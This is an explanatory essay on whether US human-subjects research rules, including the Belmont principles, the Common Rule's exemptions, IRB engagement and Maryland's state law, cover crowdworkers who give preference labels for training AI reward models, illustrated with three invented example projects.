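# Whether US human-subjects review categories fit crowdsourced human feedback for training AI

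## What the Belmont Report and the Common Rule say, and how human feedback is collected

Human feedback consists of the comparisons, ratings, corrections and written examples that people supply to train or test an AI model. Much of it comes from crowdworkers, who do small tasks for pay through an online platform or a data-labelling vendor. In the United States, a project that collects this feedback may count as human-subjects research. The federal regulation for such research is the Common Rule (45 CFR part 46, subpart A). Some projects need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research with people. Others qualify for a shorter, expedited review, and some are exempt from most of the rule's requirements.

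Federal officials wrote the exempt and expedited categories into regulations and notices over several decades, mostly with surveys, school tests and medical samples in mind. People often wrongly credit the categories to the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles. A reviewer deciding whether a labelling project is exempt is therefore interpreting a regulation. Whether the project treats its workers fairly is a separate question, and the Belmont principles may lead to a different answer.

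Researchers who use crowdworkers seldom report IRB approval or exemption. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) examined the 6,776 papers that three leading language technology conferences accepted between 2015 and 2020, and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Of those, 122 discussed payment and 14 (2%) mentioned IRB approval or exemption. Some authors may have gone through a review without reporting it, so the share of studies reviewed is probably higher.

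### The three Belmont principles

In July 1974, the National Research Act created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Part of the commission's job was to identify the ethical principles that should underlie research with people. Its members discussed these principles for four days in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, and at monthly meetings over nearly four years. The resulting Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hosts as *Read the Belmont Report*, is dated April 18, 1979. It sets out three principles and pairs each with a practical requirement.

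Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own choices, and protecting those whose ability to choose is limited. In practice it requires informed consent, which the Commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must tell people enough to decide, make sure they have understood, and put no improper pressure on them. The Commission suggested providing the information a "reasonable volunteer" would need, meaning someone who knows that the procedure is not for their own care and is deciding whether to help advance knowledge. It also warned that an excessive reward can be undue influence, and that even an ordinary one can be if the person is especially vulnerable.

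Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm, maximize the possible benefits of research and minimize its possible harms. In practice, it requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits. The Commission wanted reviewers to separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be, and to consider psychological, legal, social and economic harm as well as physical injury. Researchers should reduce the risks to those the study needs, and should ask whether it needs human subjects at all.

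Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. In practice, it requires researchers to select subjects fairly. One of the Commission's examples of injustice is the Tuskegee study, which followed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men long after an effective treatment was available. The Commission asks whether researchers chose a group for reasons related to the problem under study, or because its members were easy to reach, in a weak position or easy to manipulate. Wider social patterns can also make selection unfair, even when each researcher behaves well.

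The Belmont Report does not list kinds of research that can skip review or take a shorter form of it. In its discussion of projects that mix research with treatment, the Commission gave the general rule that an activity with any element of research should go through review. According to its summary, the report differs from most of the Commission's others in making no specific recommendations for administrative action. Instead, the Commission asked the department to adopt the whole text as a statement of policy. It accepted that the principles would not settle every dispute and offered them as a framework for thinking a case through.

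### Where the exempt and expedited categories came from

Part of the confusion probably arises because the same Commission did propose expedited review in a different document, its report on IRBs, which appeared in the Federal Register on November 30, 1978. The Commission recommended quicker review for research that recurs regularly, carries no more than minimal risk (roughly, the risk found in daily life or routine examinations) and raises no serious ethical issue. It named ten suitable kinds of procedure, including collecting hair and nail clippings, recording voices, and giving questionnaires, interviews and standard psychological tests to normal volunteers. It did not propose exempting any research from review. It discussed exemption only in terms of when an IRB could waive informed consent.

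HHS (1981) introduced the exemptions in its final regulations of January 26, 1981. Subject to conditions, they covered five kinds of research: normal educational practices, educational tests, surveys and interviews, observation of public behaviour, and the study of existing data. Nearly 300 people and organisations had commented on the idea of exemptions, and the overwhelming majority supported it because they expected it to free IRBs to concentrate on riskier work. The few opponents thought an IRB should rule on the protections in all of an institution's research.

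For surveys, this overrode the Commission, which had wanted an experienced IRB member to look at each one, if only briefly. HHS decided that most surveys needed no IRB review at all. It reasoned that past survey and observation research had left no evidence of adverse consequences, and very little evidence of any risk beyond a breach of confidentiality. This reasoning sensibly covers the harm a leaked answer can do, but not harm from the question itself, which is the main worry when a worker's job is to read descriptions of violence all day. It matters a good deal for labelling projects because a preference label looks more like a survey answer than like anything else on the 1981 lists.

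The same issue of the Federal Register carried the first list of research eligible for expedited review. The list had ten categories. Most were medical, and one covered studies of behaviour, perception, cognition and game theory. HHS deliberately kept the list narrow and expected to revise it once IRBs had some experience.

Ten years later, most of the government moved to a single text. The Federal Register (1991) notice of June 18, 1991 set out the requirements "as a common rule", hence the name, and 15 departments and agencies adopted it. The Common Rule had its own section of exemptions but relied on the 1981 list for expedited review. On November 9, 1998, HHS replaced that list with a revised version containing nine categories, after receiving 108 comments jointly with the Food and Drug Administration. Under the 1998 notice, an activity is not minimal risk merely because it is on the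 list, and the reviewer still has to judge the particular project. The 1998 list is still in use. HHS's web page for the regulations, *45 CFR 46* (2016), linked to it when officials last modified the page in March 2026.

The most recent large revision of the Common Rule appeared in the Federal Register (2017) on January 19, 2017, after a proposal that drew more than 2,100 comments. It added exempt categories based on how risky the research is. For some of them, it created limited IRB review, a narrower check mainly of privacy and confidentiality. It also introduced broad consent, which lets a person agree in advance to future research on identifiable information. The drafters explained that much research now consists of analysing stored data, where the risks are largely "informational, not physical". Amendments in 2018 delayed the general compliance date by about a year, to January 21, 2019.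 The resulting text, in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), has eight exempt categories.

The 2017 preamble describes the three Belmont principles as underlying the Common Rule, and the rule requires an agency head who decides whether an activity is covered to do so consistently with them. The conditions for IRB approval also include Belmont's three practical requirements. The board must find that investigators will seek informed consent, that the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits, and that the selection of subjects is equitable. But a board makes these findings only for projects that come before it, and most of them are not required for exempt projects. An exemption therefore removes the step at which someone other than the investigator would apply the Belmont principles.

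### What an IRB is, and the order of decisions

An IRB has at least five members of varied backgrounds. Under the HHS text, at least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one no other tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions but takes no other part in the review. The board can approve a project, require changes or reject it. For an ordinary review, a majority of members must be present at a meeting, including a nonscientific one, and a project passes if a majority of those present vote for it. In expedited review, the chair or one or more experienced members chosen by the chair can do everything the full board can except reject the project.

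Six decisions lead to one or other of these reviews, or to none:

1. Covered: does the Common Rule apply to this organisation and this work?
2. Research: is the project a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge?
3. Human subject: does the investigator obtain information about living people, in one of the ways the rule describes?
4. Exempt: does everything the people do fall within the exempt categories, and does the project meet their conditions?
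5. Expedited: if it is not exempt, is the risk minimal and are all the procedures on the 1998 list?
6. Full board: if not, the IRB reviews the project at a meeting.

If the answer at any of the first three steps is "no", the Common Rule does not apply. If the answer at the fourth is "yes", most of the rule's requirements do not apply, though some exemptions depend on limited IRB review. HHS publishes flow charts for working through these questions, *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts* (2020). Consent requirements are the same whether a project qualifies for expedited review or goes to the full board.

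Risk hardly matters before the fourth step, and only the fifth tests it directly. An early step can exclude a project because of its funder or purpose, however unpleasant the work may be for the people doing it.

### From a worker's choice to a trained model

Shmueli and colleagues sorted the crowd tasks in the 703 papers they surveyed into three types. In labelling (34% of tasks), workers attach a category to existing data, such as by marking a post as sarcastic. In evaluation (43%), they score or rank something, often text that a model produced. In production (23%), they write new material. About one paper in ten combined two or more types. Comparing a model's replies is evaluation in this scheme, though developers usually call it labelling.

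A preference-labelling task begins with a prompt, which is a question or instruction like one a user might type. The developer may take it from records of real use, pay someone to write it or generate it with a model. The model under training then produces two replies, which differ because its output is partly random. A worker reads the prompt and both replies and picks the better reply under the developer's guidelines. These might put accuracy above politeness, or require workers to mark down a reply that would help someone commit a crime. The worker's choice is the preference label. Some developers also ask workers to rate how much better the chosen reply was, or to explain the choice in a sentence.

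Developers usually receive more than the worker's choice. Platforms identify each worker by a persistent code, the worker ID, and Amazon Mechanical Turk also gives researchers the time a worker spent on each task. Developers use this information to pay workers and check quality. They can send the same pair to several workers, include pairs with an obvious answer, and look for people who answer faster than anyone could read the pair.

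Next the developer trains a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the score r. The usual formula turns the scores of two replies into the probability that a worker will prefer one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp is the exponential function. The formula is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. The result depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both does not change it.

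Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the probability that a worker prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. With equal scores it would be 50%, and with a gap of 2, about 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the labels. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the worker's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the worker picks A and 1.31 if the worker picks B. The larger penalty leads to a stronger adjustment, which narrows the gap between the two scores. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle.

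The reward model can then replace the workers in scoring the main model's answers to new prompts. A training algorithm uses these scores to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. Some developers leave out the separate reward model and apply the same formula directly to the main model. In both cases, the labels influence replies to prompts that no worker saw.

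The formula has no term for the worker. The score depends only on the prompt and the reply, so everyone who compares the same two replies contributes to the same score gap. If 100 workers compare A and B, and 73 choose A, those labels taken alone are best fit by a gap of ln(73/27), or about 0.99. The gap would be the same if every worker were torn and had roughly a three in four chance of picking A, or if the 27 who chose B all belonged to one religious group and found A insulting. This is because the reward model is fitted without information about who the workers are or why they chose a reply.

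A developer can fairly cite this as a sign that the project studies replies, not the people rating them, but it does not settle whether those people are human subjects. The legal definition depends on what an investigator obtains about a person and does with it, and the stored record contains a good deal that the formula does not use.

### Three example projects

The three projects below are invented examples for applying the six decisions, with details chosen to lead to different answers.

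| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A federally funded university lab | The same lab | A vendor working for a company |
| People | 200 workers | 1,500 people | 300 contractors |
| Task | 20,000 comparisons of which reply is more helpful | Questions on demographics and values, then rating replies on contested topics | Writing prompts that elicit harmful replies, and rating violent and sexual text |
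| Time per person | 2.5 hours | 1 hour of rating | 390 hours |
| Data and disclosure | The lab deletes worker IDs before training | The lab releases the ratings under pseudonyms | The vendor does not name its client |

Project A is preference labelling in its simplest form. Each worker makes 100 comparisons at 90 seconds each, which takes 2.5 hours per worker and 500 hours in total. The lab wants a reward model and doesn't plan to analyse the workers, but it does keep their IDs until shortly before training starts.

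In Project B, the same lab studies the disagreement between raters that the reward-model formula in Project A would reduce to a score gap. It asks people about their backgrounds and values to see how ratings of the same reply vary between groups. The resulting file links each person's background and values to their judgments on contested topics, and the lab intends to give it, with pseudonyms in place of names, to anyone who wants it.

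Project C combines production with evaluation, and it is more like a job than the other two projects. Each of the 300 contractors works 30 hours a week for 13 weeks, for a total of 117,000 hours across the group. Each contractor works 156 times as long as a worker on Project A. They think up ways to get harmful replies out of a model and read violent and sexual text. The vendor does not name the client, so they do not know which company will use their work.

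## Does the rule cover the organisation and the project?

Under the HHS text, the Common Rule applies to human-subjects research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if the agency has adopted the rule. *There Oughta Be a Law* (Meyer, 2020) lists 16 departments and agencies that had signed the revised version by October 2019, including the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy, which all fund computing research. A project funded by a grant from any of these agencies falls under the rule.

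An institution can be public or private under the rule. A company that accepts a federal research grant takes on the same duties for that project as a university would, but the rule does not cover its other work. The rule also covers federally supported research in other countries, so hiring workers abroad does not avoid it. However, an agency head may accept local procedures that protect people at least as well. This matters for crowdwork because a large share of Mechanical Turk's workers live in countries such as India and Bangladesh, as Shmueli and colleagues note.

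An institution that does non-exempt research with federal money must give a written assurance that it will follow the rule, and must certify to the funding agency that an IRB has approved the particular study. Work cannot start until the agency has the certification. Other agencies will accept a single Federalwide Assurance filed with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which interprets and enforces the rule for HHS. Exempt research needs neither an assurance nor a certification.

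Many universities apply the rule more widely than the law requires. The assurance form let institutions check a box promising to apply the rule to all their research, whoever funded it. By Meyer's figures, between 74% and 90% of institutions historically did so. HHS announced in 2017 that it planned to remove the option, but commenters had told it that almost all institutions already reviewed unfunded research under their own policies. A doctoral student with no grant may therefore have to submit a labelling study to the same IRB as a funded colleague, though this requirement comes from university policy, which the university can change.

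Legally, the rule applies to individual projects, so one federal grant does not bring a company's whole labelling operation under it. *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, by Kaushik, Lipton and London, instead describes the rule as applying only to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it, which is roughly how universities apply it in practice.

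HHS has twice considered applying the rule more widely. In 2011 it suggested requiring any US institution with some federal funding for human-subjects research to apply the rule to all its human-subjects studies, which would have covered every such study at most research universities. By 2015 it had narrowed the idea to clinical trials. In the preamble to the 2017 revision, HHS dropped the narrower version too, agreeing with commenters that the proposal "would benefit from further deliberation".

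### When an organisation is "engaged"

A labelling project can involve a university, a platform, a vendor and a company, but only the institutions "engaged" in the research need an assurance. HHS guidance issued in October 2008 explains which institutions are engaged. The guidance applies only to non-exempt human-subjects research that HHS conducts or supports, so, strictly, a reviewer should decide whether a project is exempt before asking which institutions are engaged.

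In general, an institution is engaged if its employees or agents do any of the following for the research:

- obtain data about the subjects by intervening or interacting with them;
- obtain identifiable private information about the subjects;
- obtain the subjects' informed consent.

An institution that receives an award for the research directly from HHS is engaged in the research even if another organisation does all the work with people. So a university with such an award cannot avoid review by sending its labelling to a vendor.

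The vendor may fall outside the rule, because HHS makes an exception for firms that perform a commercial or other service for investigators. The exception applies only if the service does not merit professional recognition or authorship, the firm typically performs it for non-research purposes, and the firm's staff do not administer an intervention that the study is testing. HHS's examples include a laboratory that runs routine blood tests and a company that transcribes interviews.

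A labelling vendor recruits people, gives them instructions and collects their judgments, so it is closer to a survey firm than to either example. OHRP explained in *Determining When Institutions Are Engaged in Research* (2009) that a firm hired only to administer a survey could use the exception. Asking questions is normally an interaction and not an intervention, so the firm may have no intervention to administer. The firm could do some research surveys and still qualify, provided that most of its surveys were for other purposes.

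Most labelling vendors would pass the authorship condition, since companies seldom name vendors as authors. They would also pass the condition on interventions if the workers only compare replies, but not if the study tests ways of organising the work. Kaushik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, run by Kaushik and others, in which some workers wrote questions about a passage and others wrote questions that a trained model would answer wrongly. The experiment tested how the two set-ups affected what people wrote. A vendor that ran such a comparison for a university would be administering the intervention under test.

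The condition about non-research purposes is harder, because it depends on what a vendor's other customers are doing. A vendor meets it if companies that buy labels to improve their chatbots are developing products, since its usual work is then not research. If model development counts as research under the rule, most of the vendor's business is research and it fails the condition. A vendor that fails might still not be engaged in the research. OHRP (2011) decided that an institution running a data centre for investigators elsewhere was not engaged, even though it did not typically provide those services for non-research purposes.

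According to OHRP, a survey firm that obtains consent for the research is generally engaged, whatever else it does. A vendor that puts the study's consent form into its own sign-up process would probably be engaged too. The university can avoid this by collecting consent itself. Otherwise, the vendor can get its own assurance, the two organisations can agree that the vendor's staff are the university's agents, or in some circumstances the university can extend its assurance to individual vendor staff by written agreement.

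Even if a vendor is kept "not engaged", its workers are still part of the study, and the university must get the whole project reviewed. But the university's IRB then depends on the university for information about the vendor, which deals with the workers every day and has made no promise to the government to follow the rule.

### The Facebook study

The best-known dispute over engagement concerns a study in which a company collected the data and a university helped to interpret it. In June 2014 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of emotional contagion on Facebook. Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see how the changes would affect their moods. One author, Adam Kramer, worked at Facebook, and the other two, Jeffrey Hancock and Jamie Guillory, did their part of the work at Cornell University. Many users objected that they had never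 agreed to take part. The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) reported Facebook's reply that everyone who accepts its terms of service agrees to experiments.

Cornell's IRB did not review the experiment. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces the university's statement, which described the Cornell work as initial discussions, analysis of the results and help with the paper. Facebook had conducted the research independently, and Hancock had seen results but no data. The IRB therefore concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research". According to VentureBeat, Meyer agreed that OHRP's policy did not require a Cornell review.

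On the facts in that statement, the conclusion fits the 2008 guidance. Writing a paper about a study does not make an institution engaged, and the guidance does not list discussing a design or reading a table of averages among the activities that do. Much depends, though, on what "results" means. A Cornell spokesperson also told The Cornell Daily Sun that neither researcher was directly involved in collecting user data. That fact alone would not have been enough to support the conclusion, because an institution can become engaged by analysing identifiable records that someone else collected.

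The more serious problem is that nobody else had to review the study either. If HHS had funded it, at least one institution would have had to be engaged, so a finding that Cornell was not engaged would have left Facebook with the duty to have the study reviewed. Facebook did everything that makes an institution engaged, but without federal support it had no such federal duty. A company could use the same arrangement for human feedback by collecting the ratings itself and having academic co-authors analyse the averages. Splitting collection from analysis raises further problems when someone later uses the data for a new purpose.

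### What counts as research

For the rule to apply, a project that passes the coverage test must also be research. The core of the definition is "a systematic investigation", including "research development, testing, and evaluation", that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition applies whether or not the programme that pays for the work is called research.

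The definition comes from the Belmont Report's distinction between research and practice. The report defines practice as interventions designed solely to improve the well-being of a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and permit conclusions, and so to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A doctor who tries something new on one patient is not doing research merely because it is new.

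Congress had asked the Commission to separate research from the routine practice of medicine, and that distinction works best in medicine. Labelling workers are not patients. Their work is supposed to improve a product, and any benefit goes to the developer and the product's users. The emphasis on purpose does carry over to labelling, so the same 20,000 comparisons could be research in one project and ordinary quality control in another.

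In the 2017 revision, HHS kept the old wording of the general definition and listed four kinds of activity that are not research: scholarly and journalistic work about specific individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and authorised operations in support of national security. Only the last is likely to matter for labelling, for instance if an intelligence agency has people rate the output of a system it uses in its operations. HHS had also proposed excluding certain quality-improvement and programme-improvement activities, but left both proposals out of the final rule. A developer therefore cannot rely on an exclusion for product improvement and has to show that the work does not meet the general definition.

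Much product development easily meets that test. Suppose a company has workers compare the new version of its chatbot with the old one to decide whether to release it. The comparison is a systematic evaluation, but the company wants to know only about its own two versions. If it instead varies the length of replies to find out whether people mistake long answers for accurate ones, it is asking about people and language models in general. A study designed to answer that question is research even if the company also hopes to sell a better chatbot, because the definition doesn't require generalizable knowledge to be the only purpose.

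Shmueli and colleagues write that the definition of research typically includes academic work but not research in industry. The text of the rule has no such exception. Industrial research usually falls outside the rule because it has no federal support, not because of how the rule defines research. This difference matters in practice in a state that has removed the funding condition but kept the federal definition.

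A published method is harder to classify. Publication is good evidence that a project was meant to add to general knowledge, and some IRBs come close to making it the test. Loyola University, in guidance that Kaushik and colleagues quote, first asks whether the data will be publicly presented or published. Shmueli and colleagues object that the definition does not depend on publication, and its text supports them. A study can aim at general knowledge and never be published, perhaps because reviewers reject it. For quality improvement projects in hospitals, OHRP similarly treats an intention to publish as neither necessary nor sufficient for a project to count as research.

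A company that collects labels for a product and writes a paper a year later on what it learned was not necessarily doing research when it collected them, though it probably was if it planned the paper from the start. Since outsiders can rarely check what a developer intended, a dated project plan is better evidence than a later recollection. Universities handle changes of plan differently. For example, Shmueli and colleagues report that the University of Michigan lets faculty or students apply for permission to use data from a class assignment if their plans change, while Winthrop University does not approve research retroactively and warns researchers that they may have to collect the data again.

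The people who collect labels for a released dataset may have no hypothesis. Kaushik and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often gather large datasets to support future work in a broad field, and settle on questions later. This collection can still count as research, though one could argue that there is no investigation without a question, because the definition includes research development and covers work designed to "contribute to" general knowledge as well as work that produces it. On any natural reading, a lab that builds a preference dataset for other researchers to study is doing research. A company that puts its old labels online as a courtesy has a better case that the original collection was not research.

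### State laws that reach private research

The Common Rule leaves in place any state law that gives human subjects additional protection. Maryland's is the most important for AI developers. *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, as published by FindLaw, requires anyone conducting research using a human subject to follow the federal regulations. This applies to "all research using a human subject", despite any federal provision that limits the regulations to certain research. The Maryland Attorney General describes the law, which took effect on October 1, 2002, as applying the federal rules to all research in the state regardless of funding source. The law also requires IRBs to give their minutes, with confidential material removed, to anyone who asks. Virginia has also extended review and consent requirements to research without federal funding.

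Maryland takes its definitions of "research" and "human subject" from the federal regulations, as FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001* shows. Product development that is not research under the Common Rule is therefore not research in Maryland either. Maryland defines the federal regulations to include later revisions, so the exemptions added in 2018 probably apply there too. A strict reader could argue that Maryland has set the exemptions aside because they limit the rule to certain research. The Attorney General's emphasis on funding makes that reading less likely.

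James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, tried to use the statute against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, which had also experimented on its users. In September 2014 he wrote to the state's attorney general, Doug Gansler, saying that both companies had done research on people in Maryland without consent or IRB approval. He had asked each company for its IRB minutes. According to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, Facebook refused and OkCupid did not reply, which Grimmelmann took as an admission that they had no IRBs. Facebook responded that neither the Common Rule nor Maryland law applied to research in these circumstances. *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) sets out the scholarly version of the complaint.

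Critics thought Grimmelmann's interpretation was too broad. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* argues that it would put companies in many industries at risk of breaking the law whenever they tested a change to a product. The definition of research answers much of this criticism, because a shop owner who tries two layouts to see which sells more wants to learn about that shop. The criticism is stronger for a company that tests a feature and then blogs about the lessons, and much weaker for Facebook, whose study appeared in a scientific journal as a finding about human emotion.

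Gansler promised to look into the allegations and said he wanted to ask the companies whether they had given users enough notice and whether they planned to do anything similar. No court seems to have decided whether the Maryland law covers a company's experiments on its users, let alone its labelling. Under FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2004*, the attorney general can seek an injunction or other relief, but may not duplicate federal enforcement or bring a case where a federal agency has determined that an investigation is not warranted. It is unclear from the statute whether a federal refusal for lack of jurisdiction would count as such a determination.

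Federal enforcement is light even where jurisdiction is clear. By Meyer's count, OHRP closed 15 compliance evaluations in 2016, one in 2017, one in 2018 and two in the part of 2019 it covered. The pressure on a university to comply probably comes more from its own research office and the risk to its grants than from federal inspectors.

When work is remote, it can be unclear which state's law applies. Mark Rothstein, a scholar of health law, asks whether research with researchers and participants in different states is governed by the law of the researcher's state, the participant's state, or whichever state has the strictest law. A labelling project can have workers in dozens of states. To be safe, a developer could treat any research with workers in Maryland as if the Maryland law applied.

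### The three projects at the first two steps

Project A, the 20,000 comparisons of helpfulness, falls under the Common Rule if the university lab's federal grant pays for it. If the money comes from elsewhere, the university's own policy probably still requires the same IRB to review it. The project is probably also research, because a lab with a research grant normally wants to learn something that others can use, such as whether a training method works, and the comparisons help answer that question. The exception would be if the lab only wanted a better assistant for its own staff.

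Project B is easier to judge because it studies a general question, how ratings vary between groups of people, and the lab plans to share the file. If the grant supports the study, Project B passes both tests. The lab might also hire a survey firm to recruit the 1,500 people. If the project is not exempt, the firm might still be "not engaged" if it only asks the questions, but not if it also takes consent.

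The Common Rule does not apply to Project C because the vendor and its client have no federal support for the work. The project is most likely product development rather than research, since the client wants its own model to refuse harmful requests. If the client also planned to publish a general account of how people get models to misbehave, part of the project would be research, but the rule still would not apply.

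The answer for Project C could also change if a federal agency is funding the client's research, or if the project has both a research purpose and a link to Maryland. The contractors would have difficulty finding out whether either is true, because the vendor does not tell them who the client is.

### Review where the law does not require it

Meyer describes several companies that arrange ethics review voluntarily. The genetic-testing company 23andMe sends much of its research to an independent IRB, including work with non-identifiable information that would fall outside the Common Rule even if the rule applied to the company. Microsoft and Fitbit, which makes wearable health trackers, have used outside IRBs for some projects and internal review for most of the rest. Facebook has also described an internal process for reviewing its research.

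These arrangements show that a company can run an ethics review when federal rules don't require one. They are weak evidence about labelling because they developed around studies of customers and patients, and a company may not regard its labellers as study participants. The company also decides which projects are reviewed and who sits on the board. A voluntary board can consist entirely of employees, without the outside member that federal rules require on an IRB.

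The difference in treatment can also work against universities. Shmueli and colleagues worry that classifying every crowdworker as a human subject would have a "chilling effect" on academic research and put it at a disadvantage to industry, especially where the IRB is slow. This is a fair objection to putting every labelling task through a burdensome review, but a weaker one to a short review that applies to everyone, which a conference can ask for regardless of who employs the authors.

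The main conferences now do something like this. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist covering the instructions and pay they gave crowdworkers, the risks to participants, and whether they obtained IRB approval or an equivalent. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checklist covers recruitment, pay, consent, and whether an ethics board approved the data collection or found it exempt. Both apply to company papers as well as academic ones. But the answers are self-reported, and an author whose employer and country require no review can truthfully report that there was none. The checklists also don't cover datasets that companies never write about.

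Shmueli and colleagues found that 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers mentioned IRB approval or exemption, in a period before these questions became routine. None of the 141 papers from 2015 and 2016 did, compared with five of 189 in 2019 and five of 180 in 2020, both under 3%. The figures end before preference labelling became a standard way to train chatbots, and they cover conference papers on language technology, so they cannot show how often AI companies review such work today.

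Two well-known papers from 2022 describe similar labour differently. In both cases, people judged a language model's output so that a developer could train it. DeepMind's paper on Sparrow, a dialogue model, describes them as research participants who gave informed consent, and reports that an independent ethics committee reviewed the study design, including the rates of pay. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors whom the company hired after a screening test.

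## Are the workers human subjects?

Whether a worker is a human subject under the Common Rule depends on the definition in 45 CFR 46.102(e)(1), and most of the disagreement is about the words "about whom" in that definition. DeepMind called its raters participants and OpenAI called its labellers contractors, but these terms do not determine the workers' status, and neither does payment. Shmueli and colleagues quote a claim in Carnegie Mellon University teaching material that paid labelling needs no IRB approval, and reply that researchers routinely pay human subjects for their time.

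### The definition

In the HHS text, a human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator conducting research does at least one of the following:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

The first way to meet the definition requires contact with the subject. Interaction includes any communication between investigator and subject, and Shmueli and colleagues argue that a researcher who posts a task on Mechanical Turk and collects the answers has interacted with the workers. An intervention manipulates people or their surroundings for research purposes. Asking workers to compare two replies is an interaction, and giving half of them stricter instructions to see how their choices change is also an intervention.

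The investigator must also use, study or analyse the information. Kaushik and colleagues treat "uses" as the broadest of these verbs, and training a reward model on preference labels clearly uses them. An ordinary labelling task therefore meets every requirement of the first route, except that it may not meet the "about whom" requirement.

The second route, through identifiable private information, requires no contact with the workers. Private information includes anything people provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily tell who the person is, or if the person's identity comes attached to it. Workers could therefore be human subjects even if the researcher never deals with them but receives a vendor's file of their names and ratings.

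Since either route is enough, anonymous data can still come from human subjects. Under guidance that HHS issued in January 2018, investigators who collect information through interaction and then use it are doing human-subjects research even if they remove every identifier before using it, because they removed the identifiers themselves and might still be able to tell who was who. So Project A's plan to delete worker IDs before training does not decide whether its workers are human subjects.

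The rule does not define "about whom", a phrase that applies to both routes. The information that researchers gather must be about the person, but the person need not be the topic of the study. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of researchers who measure patients' blood pressure to learn how a treatment affects everyone with a disease. The patients are human subjects even though the researchers are not interested in any one of them. It is hard to judge whether a preference label is information about the worker who gives it.

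### Information from a worker or about a worker

Some crowdsourcing studies are easy to classify. Kaushik and colleagues describe one in which Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea asked workers to write seven truths and seven plausible lies, recorded their age and gender, and analysed how deception varied with both. In another, researchers paired workers, had one recommend a film to the other, and studied which ways of talking succeeded. In both studies, the researchers used the workers' writing to learn how people behave, so the workers were human subjects.

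Kaushik and colleagues argue that labelling data to train a model is usually different. A worker who marks the nouns in a sentence supplies information, but the information is about the sentence. It comes from the worker without being about the worker. The argument has four steps:

1. The status of a task depends on what the task involves, whoever does it.
2. Researchers often do the same labelling themselves, especially for small datasets. One team marked the passages that justified a label, for instance, and a later team paid crowdworkers to do similar marking.
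3. The researcher and the crowdworker must therefore have the same status. Either both belong to the research team or both are human subjects.
4. Researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves, so the crowdworkers are not human subjects either. They are extra hands for the research team.

The fourth step matters most, because the first three would also be consistent with counting everyone as a subject. In the longer preprint of their article, Kaushik and colleagues give two more arguments for it. First, the labels help to build the tools of the research, such as a trained model, and are not the evidence the researchers analyse to reach their conclusions. Second, members of any research team constantly give each other information that contributes to the results. If giving such information made someone a human subject, every laboratory technician would be one, which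 Kaushik and colleagues call "absurd".

This second reason counts against an IRB that ignores the words "about whom", but not against someone who takes them seriously and thinks that a preference is information about the person who holds it. Marking nouns and choosing between two replies may differ in whether they produce information about the worker.

One could also object that researchers know what the work is for and can redesign it or stop, while a crowdworker may know only the instructions and the pay. Kaushik and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that unionized and non-unionized workers, or employees and contractors, can have different protections for identical work, but that this does not change what the work is. This seems to be the right reading of the definition. However, it leaves the protection of labellers to employment law, as Kaushik and colleagues want,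 and US employment law protects independent contractors much less than employees.

### What a label reveals

Shmueli and colleagues separate objective labelling, where the right answer does not depend on the worker, from subjective labelling, where it may. Emotion labels might reveal a worker's mood or personality, and hate speech labels might indicate political views. Evaluation tasks, such as comparing a model's replies, can reflect a worker's values and beliefs. They rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as low for objective labelling, medium for subjective labelling and evaluation, and high for writing new text. They based these ratings on their own judgment, not on a test of how much anyone could infer.

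Timing data from platforms may also reveal something about a worker. Mechanical Turk lets researchers restrict a task by age, financial situation, political affiliation and other attributes. A lab that opens its task only to supporters of one party learns each respondent's politics without having to ask.

Shmueli and colleagues call the status of crowdworkers a "gray area" in some cases, and accept that some tasks may not require an IRB application. Kaushik and colleagues describe them as suggesting that all crowdworkers in machine learning are human subjects, which is stronger than what they concluded. The two groups agree about a study of how people lie, and probably about marking nouns, but differ over tasks in between, which include most preference labelling.

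Shmueli and colleagues also quote a distinction that Benton and colleagues made in 2017. Benton and colleagues wrote that people who annotate text to train a model are not human subjects, because the research does not study their actions, but that they may be if the goal is to learn how humans annotate. Shmueli and colleagues reply that the distinction is less clear than that, because a label can contain information about the worker whatever the researcher's goal.

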